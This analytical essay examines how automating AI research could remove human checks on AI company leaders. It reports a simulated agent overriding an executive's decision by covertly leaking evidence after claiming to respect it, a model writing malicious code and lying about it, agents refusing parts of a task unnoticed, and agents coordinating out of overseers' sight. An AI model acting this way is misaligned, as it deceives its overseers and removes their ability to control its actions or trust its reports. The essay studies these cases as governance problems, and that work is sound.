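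Piper is right that the companies plan to need much less human attention for each piece of research, but her title goes further than their stated plans. OpenAI still wants people to supervise its automated researcher, and a company can plan to supervise its agents less closely without intending to lose control of them. Whether the companies would lose control depends on how much human attention control requires.

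### Do executives need to read the work?

The head of a company with 180,000 employees reads almost none of what they produce. She sets goals and budgets, looks closely at a few things, and relies on deputies for the rest. Aghion and Tirole would say she has less real authority than her title implies, because they think top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. But she can focus on the decisions she cares about most, and few people would call her powerless.

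Random sampling can also reveal misbehaviour when people review only a tiny fraction of transcripts. If agents misbehave in one out of every thousand transcripts, someone who reads 3,000 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, whether the agents produced a million transcripts that week or 100 million. For behaviour that occurs in one out of every million transcripts, the chance falls to 0.3%.

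AI assistants can help find such rare cases. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). One person reading full-time, at five minutes per transcript, would have needed about 20,000 years. A small group with tools like this can investigate far more than the managers of a human workforce could, at least when it knows what to look for.

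Sometimes nobody needs to read the agents' work. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read them. But a computer checked the final proof, so mathematicians can rely on the result without following how the agents reached it. The proof is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. No computer can check in the same way whether a new model is safe to release, or whether a line of research is worth a year of the company's chips.

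For those questions, overseers would have to trust AI systems roughly as executives trust their deputies. The agents would have to pursue the company's goals even in the millions of sessions that nobody reads. The assistants that check them would have to report bad news, including about systems very similar to themselves, and make different mistakes from one another. If one checker misses one serious flaw in ten, adding an equally good checker with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the misses to one in a hundred, but adding an exact copy of the first might catch nothing more.

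AI systems have not yet proved this reliable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies can't guarantee that their agents are aligned, meaning that the agents reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Executives have other reasons to trust human deputies, who have careers to protect and colleagues who might contradict them.

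People already check agents' work less directly than they used to. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that as agents take on longer tasks, people look at progress scores, passed tests and AI-written summaries instead of the work itself. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic disclosed a case in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and the people in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later. If a human employee refused an order, their manager would probably know the same day, even though an executive might take three days to find out. A company that has replaced its managers with agents would not have that manager.

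Like executives, overseers don't have to read most of the work, but they need sources of information they have good reason to trust. If the agents write the report, check it and answer every question about it, an overseer has only one source, however many agents she consults.

### Who would really be in charge?

Overseers who approve every proposal may still be in control. *Rubber stamp errors*, an online essay, points out that the possibility of a refusal can keep subordinates from proposing anything their superior would dislike. The superior then approves close to 100% of proposals because she has power. An overseer without power could have the same approval rate, so a company can't tell whether an overseer is in control by counting refusals. It would have to submit some deliberately bad proposals and see whether she rejected them.

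An overseer has real power if she can check the most important claims without relying on the agents, and if the company would accept the consequences of a refusal. People at AI companies still have this kind of power over some large decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and has kept some of them closed until someone can review them manually.

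The person directing the agents has only nominal power if everything she knows about a decision comes from them, or if the company is under too much pressure to let her refuse. Even if she understood the research perfectly, the chief executive might overrule her if a rival were a month ahead and she wanted to spend another month on tests.

When the overseers' power is nominal, whoever chose the agents' goals may be in charge. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior can bring a subordinate's aims closer to her own through recruitment and training. An AI company can shape its agents much more thoroughly than it can shape its employees. If that training worked, a chief executive who had set the agents' goals could get what she wanted without reading their reports. The other overseers would be approving her choices, which is the concentration of power that Forethought fears.

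If the training had not worked as intended, the agents' recommendations might serve goals that nobody had chosen. No human would then be in charge, even though the agents had never seized control. The executives would still meet regulators and sign documents, with agents preparing them for both. A board could also hand over control openly by appointing an AI system as chief executive, but an unannounced transfer seems more likely because nobody has to vote for it. A government that objected to the company's conduct could punish the executives who signed the documents, but the agents might carry on as before.

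The agents might gain the leverage that researchers had lost. A company that no longer employed researchers would depend on its agents to do the work, and the Claude agents that refused parts of a task show that agents can refuse work. They may have refused because Anthropic had trained them to turn down certain requests, which is different from bargaining. A company can also retrain its agents, switch them off or rent a rival's, which it can't do with people. These options protect the company only while it still has staff who know how to use them without the agents' help.

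Overseers will probably lose control over the details of research well before they lose control over whether to start a large training run or release a model. They have to understand thirty research ideas to choose the best one, but they can refuse a training run without understanding it, as long as their company can accept the delay.

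## What could check company leaders once researchers can be replaced?

An overseer can refuse a training run only while her company accepts refusals. A company that badly needs her may grant her this right today, but it could withdraw the right once AI agents can do her job. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side makes a promise that it will later have good reason to break, and the other side knows this, so it can't rely on the promise.

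The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy around this problem in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They asked why nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer people the vote when they could have promised them money instead. They argue that the poor could threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as during a war or a slump, and knew that the elites would stop paying once the threat had passed. The vote also gave them a say in later decisions.

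In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a promise can be enough if the threat returns often, because an elite that expects another crisis soon has a reason to keep its word. Researchers are in nearly the opposite position, because automation may permanently remove the leverage they get from threatening to leave. Suppose they value a ban on surveillance contracts at 10 units a year. If their leverage lasts two more years and the company then drops the ban, the ban is worth 20 to them. A ban that lasted ten years whether or not they kept their leverage would be worth 100, and one with an even chance of surviving automation would be worth 60.

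Institutions can fail too. Elites in Argentina repeatedly overthrew democracy in coups, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to last only where elites would lose more from a coup than from accepting democracy. Whether a check on company leaders lasts therefore depends partly on who could remove it and what they would lose by doing so.

### The ethics board that met once

Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they gave up an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. They wanted a clause that put their technology under an independent ethics board, which Google accepted and Mark Zuckerberg would not. The board was supposed to govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) that DeepMind built. Its members included Google's co-founder Larry Page and the philosopher Toby Ord, and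 it met only once, in 2015.

Automation didn't cause this, since the founders were still extremely hard to replace when the meetings stopped. But they now worked for Google, and they were probably the only people who could have enforced the clause. Google also didn't have to abolish the board or announce anything, because it could just not hold a second meeting.

The organisers of the DeepMind union want Google to set up an independent ethics body again. To do better than the last one, it would need members whom Google can't dismiss and a duty to publish its findings, so that outsiders would notice if it stopped reporting.

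### Employee directors and works councils

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, proposes that researchers use their scarcity to win a formal role in running their companies. They could push for an elected representative on the board and for works councils, the elected employee bodies that advise or negotiate with management in many European companies. The essay cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and predicts that AI workers' power will only grow. That prediction looks doubtful now, but the proposal would be more useful if researchers' power shrinks, because a formal role could preserve some of their influence.

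A director elected by employees would keep her vote even after the employees lost their bargaining power. She would also have access to board papers that most staff never see. But she would be one director among several, and shareholders could abolish her seat by changing the company's rules.

German law requires companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany to give employees half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, whom the owners can choose, breaks ties. Companies with more than 500 must give them a third. Smaller companies generally don't have to give them any, so a company could escape the law by replacing its staff with AI agents. A similar law for AI companies would have to set its threshold by compute or revenue instead of headcount. It would also have to specify who elects the employee directors when few employees are left.

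Works councils have less power over the decisions that matter here. In Germany, a dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the council first, but the council can usually only object. In the United States, where most frontier AI researchers work, a rule against sham unions bars employers from setting up staff committees that negotiate over pay or working conditions. A council that discussed only model safety might be legal, but executives could ignore or close it.

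### A right to refuse work

Some doctors have a legal right not to take part in abortions. This protects the doctor's conscience, but the hospital finds someone else to do the procedure. A contractual right to refuse military work would likewise protect a researcher's conscience, but once an AI agent could replace her, the company could give the work to the agent.

The right would also be hard to enforce against a company that no longer needed her. It couldn't lawfully fire her for refusing, but it could make her redundant along with fifty others whose jobs AI agents had taken over. A longer notice period or a large payment on dismissal would make this more expensive, but the added cost would be small for a company that spends over $100 million a day on compute.

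### Whistleblower law in 2026

Whistleblower protection depends on courts rather than researchers' bargaining power, so it should survive automation better. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. Pistillo and colleagues list SB 53 among the laws that already require AI companies to publish safety information.

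The act's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger by accident might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. An employee who learned that her chief executive was secretly training a model to obey him alone might struggle to qualify for protection, unless the company had also lied about its safety practices.

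If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is hard to prove for a company that badly needs its researchers, but a company that had just replaced half of its researchers with agents could do so much more easily.

European laws protect whistleblowers more broadly in some ways. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects former employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. In 2026 Liguori revealed that her Google DeepMind contract included a lifelong ban on criticism, but that ban probably couldn't stop her from making such a disclosure. These laws will still be useful after research is automated, but only to people with enough access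 to learn something worth reporting.

### Shares

Share ownership is an imperfect replacement for employees' leverage. Employees usually keep the shares they have earned if a company dismisses them. When Anthropic went public, its employees' holdings were worth about 15% of the company. But their class of stock lets them vote only on limited matters, and they are allowed to sell more of it over time. Those who sell their shares lose the votes that come with them, though the money may help them to speak out.

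Owning shares can also give researchers a financial reason to vote for automation that replaces them. If agents replace researchers and profits rise, a dismissed researcher with $44 million in stock may gain more from her shares than she loses in salary.

### Do researchers want what the public wants?

All these measures assume that researchers would use lasting influence well. Brookings argues that researchers have less ego at stake than executives, hear more criticism and have less reason to put the share price above everything else. It concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred in AI companies, and that some companies prefer to hire "true believers".

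There are good arguments against giving employees more power. Nobody outside the companies chose them. They are unusually rich, and many joined because they wanted to build very capable AI quickly. When OpenAI's staff exerted the most pressure, it was to restore a chief executive. A director elected by employees might vote for an earlier release because it would raise the value of their shares. Residents near a data centre or people under surveillance would still have no vote.

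This objection is strong against letting researchers decide on the public's behalf, but much weaker against protecting their ability to refuse work and disclose information. A whistleblower doesn't have to represent anyone, because she gives information to a regulator or a court, which then decides what to do. Such protections seem easier to justify than a board seat.

### AI systems that refuse illegitimate orders

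If agents replace the people who might have refused an order, companies could train the agents to refuse it. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and act. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether people are acting openly.

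Forethought proposed in 2025 that companies write such rules for all their systems, and that agents doing AI research in particular should refuse to help anyone bypass security or build secret loyalties into a model. Research agents matter most because they train their successors. A chief executive who wanted a more obedient model would have to ask the current agents to build it, and they could refuse.

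A company leader might get around a model's refusals by using a version without them, which companies sometimes make for testing. He could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different agent. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against senior executives, and independent auditors who examine the model, its training data and its training code.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The constitution says Claude should almost never lie. But Semafor reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a developer to accept it, and then claimed it was an innocent mistake. The test was about attacking computer systems, so the testers had asked for some of this. The lying is still a bad sign for anyone who hopes the same training will make a model refuse a chief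 executive.

Copies of one model also lack the variety of a human workforce. Among a thousand researchers, some will object to an order that the others accept. A thousand copies of an agent would probably all make the same judgement, so they might all refuse a bad order or all carry it out. They could also all refuse a good order, with few people left who could do the work instead.

### When Claude overrode a simulated chief executive

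In July 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which an AI agent did more than refuse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes one in which researchers placed an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a fictional Anthropic safety team under the name Atlas. Its instructions included being honest and doing the right thing "even when it's hard". Atlas then came across conflicting results from a safety test of a model the company was about to release.

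Atlas told the team and then emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas answered that it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, coached her on whistleblowing and helped her leak it.

Many people would admire an employee who did this, but Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that Claude's behaviour was "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. He asked who would be accountable, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything and Jenny had relied heavily on information it gave her. He also doubted that an AI which acts on good motives today will always do so. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned.

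Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to emphasise how dangerous AI is. He is right that the experiment can't show how often Claude would behave like this in a real office, but it does show that training a model to care about wrongdoing can lead it to go well beyond refusing.

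Lynch's objection applies much more to what Atlas did than to refusal. An agent that openly declines to prepare a release leaves people free to argue with it, give the job to someone else or change their minds. Atlas told its boss one thing and secretly did another. If agents did this regularly, executives couldn't tell a principled agent from one with aims of its own. Anthropic's constitution makes roughly the same distinction. It allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector but tells it, at least for now, to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough.

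The experiment also suggests that human staff can help check company leaders. Atlas failed to reach the outside world by itself and succeeded only through Jenny, a junior employee, so this leak would not have happened at a company without junior employees.

### Could AI agents go on strike?

Peter McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that AI agents doing most of a company's research would find it much harder than human researchers to use their leverage. If a group of agents stopped work to demand something, the company could restore them from backups made before the dispute. The strikers would then have to win over the restored copies or get help from people. He imagines an AI persuading well-known bloggers to call for a boycott because someone at the company had lied to it. He expects companies to respond by training later models to be more subservient.

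McCluskey also thought agents could hardly communicate with one another well enough to organise. He withdrew this point after learning that, when he wrote it, a significant number of OpenAI's agents had been doing so for a month without anyone noticing.

A company can end a strike that begins while AI agents are running by restoring a backup. If the refusal comes from training, however, the restored copy would refuse too, and the company would have to retrain the model or find an earlier one that doesn't refuse. AI refusal is therefore a possible check on leaders but a poor basis for bargaining. That may be a good thing, since few people want agents that bargain for themselves.

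### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and that they should hold no shares in a company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

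Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a programme that gives four organisations much less than he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as voluntary but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The terms below come from the evaluators and from press reports.

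| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Much like an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with approved staff to interview | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
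| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and some internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation, because those are the models that would replace researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI approves the evaluators Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be the most useful term, because it gives directors a source of information that executives don't control.

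Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

A worried employee could also turn to evaluators when most of her colleagues have gone, but OpenAI's rules make this difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects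 to deepen the arrangements.

#### Are they independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. He was writing in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. He argues that METR has too few people and that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. His most important point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An American bank can't make its government examiners leave, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices.

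In its November assessment, METR found a larger speed-up from AI than Anthropic had publicly acknowledged, which partly answers the charge of bias. But the assessment also supports the point about authority because, besides the redactions, Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety, and that this check was dropped partway through. OpenAI's broken promise to its superalignment team was also about how much compute would go to safety.

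Funding could also weaken outside evaluators as a check, because an evaluator that depends on an AI company for much of its income is in much the same position as an employee the company can replace. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

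### Reporting how far automation has gone

Outsiders can't respond to a loss of human checks unless they know it has happened. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. They also worry that control could fall to a handful of people, but they see a possible benefit of automation, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not tolerate.

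Several of the measures bear directly on power:

- the number and seniority of researchers
- how researchers spend their time, including the time they spend checking AI's work
- how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to start a training run
- which actions agents may take without human approval
- compute as a share of all spending on AI research

A company's headcount might fall just because it had a bad year. But if compute's share of its spending also rose and it let AI agents do more on their own, the company would probably be replacing its researchers.

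Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but totals could hide the most worrying case. If one company cut its research staff from 1,000 to 20 while its rivals hired another 980, the total would not change. A regulator would need each company's figures, even if it published only the totals.

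AI companies' reports on how far they have automated their research are voluntary and sporadic, and each company uses its own measures, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require such reports. A California state agency has recommended requiring them.

### Decisions that only people may make

Companies could also promise that people will always make certain decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest publishing a list of these decisions, which might include approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, weakening the oversight of agents and retiring a model. Companies would report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway, and the share of bad proposals planted as tests that people rejected.

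These rules are designed to keep AI systems from taking control, and by themselves they would do little to limit a chief executive. If the list requires a person to approve any weakening of oversight, the chief executive could comply by approving it alone. To spread power, the list would also have to specify how many people must agree and bar the chief executive from dismissing the others for refusing.

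### Who could remove each check?

Most of the checks that exist today depend on the leaders they are supposed to restrain.

| Check | Who could remove it | Does it work once staff are replaceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee director | Shareholders, or lawmakers where the law requires the seat | Partly, but few employees may be left to elect one |
| Right to refuse work | Executives, by giving the work to agents | Hardly |
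| Whistleblower law | Lawmakers | Yes, for people who still have access |
| Employee shares | Employees, by selling them | Yes, but the votes are limited |
| AI refusal | Whoever controls training | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Executives, by ending their access | Yes, while the access lasts |
| Reports on automation | Executives if voluntary, lawmakers if not | Yes |
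| Decisions reserved for people | Executives if voluntary, lawmakers if not | Only if several independent people must agree |

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while trying to seize power. But it thinks a company leader couldn't remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others would be awkward to remove if they worked well and people understood the reasons for them. A leader may also never try to seize power if no clear opportunity appears.

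A check is harder to remove when outsiders would notice. Google let DeepMind's ethics board lapse without an argument because few people knew whether it was meeting. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could announce it the same day, and customers, investors and regulators would ask why. The prospect of those questions gives even a revocable check some force, at least while the company cares what those people think.

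Laws are harder for a company to remove, but they give more power to governments, which might also want an obedient AI company. A law that let officials inspect a company and publish their findings would carry less of this risk than one that let them direct its research. The risk would be lower still if evaluators answered to a court or to several governments, though nobody has set up such an arrangement yet.

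Researchers could use their remaining leverage to ask for checks that don't depend on them. They might press their employer to give evaluators such as METR five-year contracts instead of six-week ones, let any employee speak to the evaluators in private, and require the consent of two outside directors before anyone weakens the monitoring of AI agents. These demands cost little money now, so executives might accept them more readily than a demand to give up a Pentagon contract. The company could still break these agreements after replacing its researchers, but the evaluators or the directors could take it to court.
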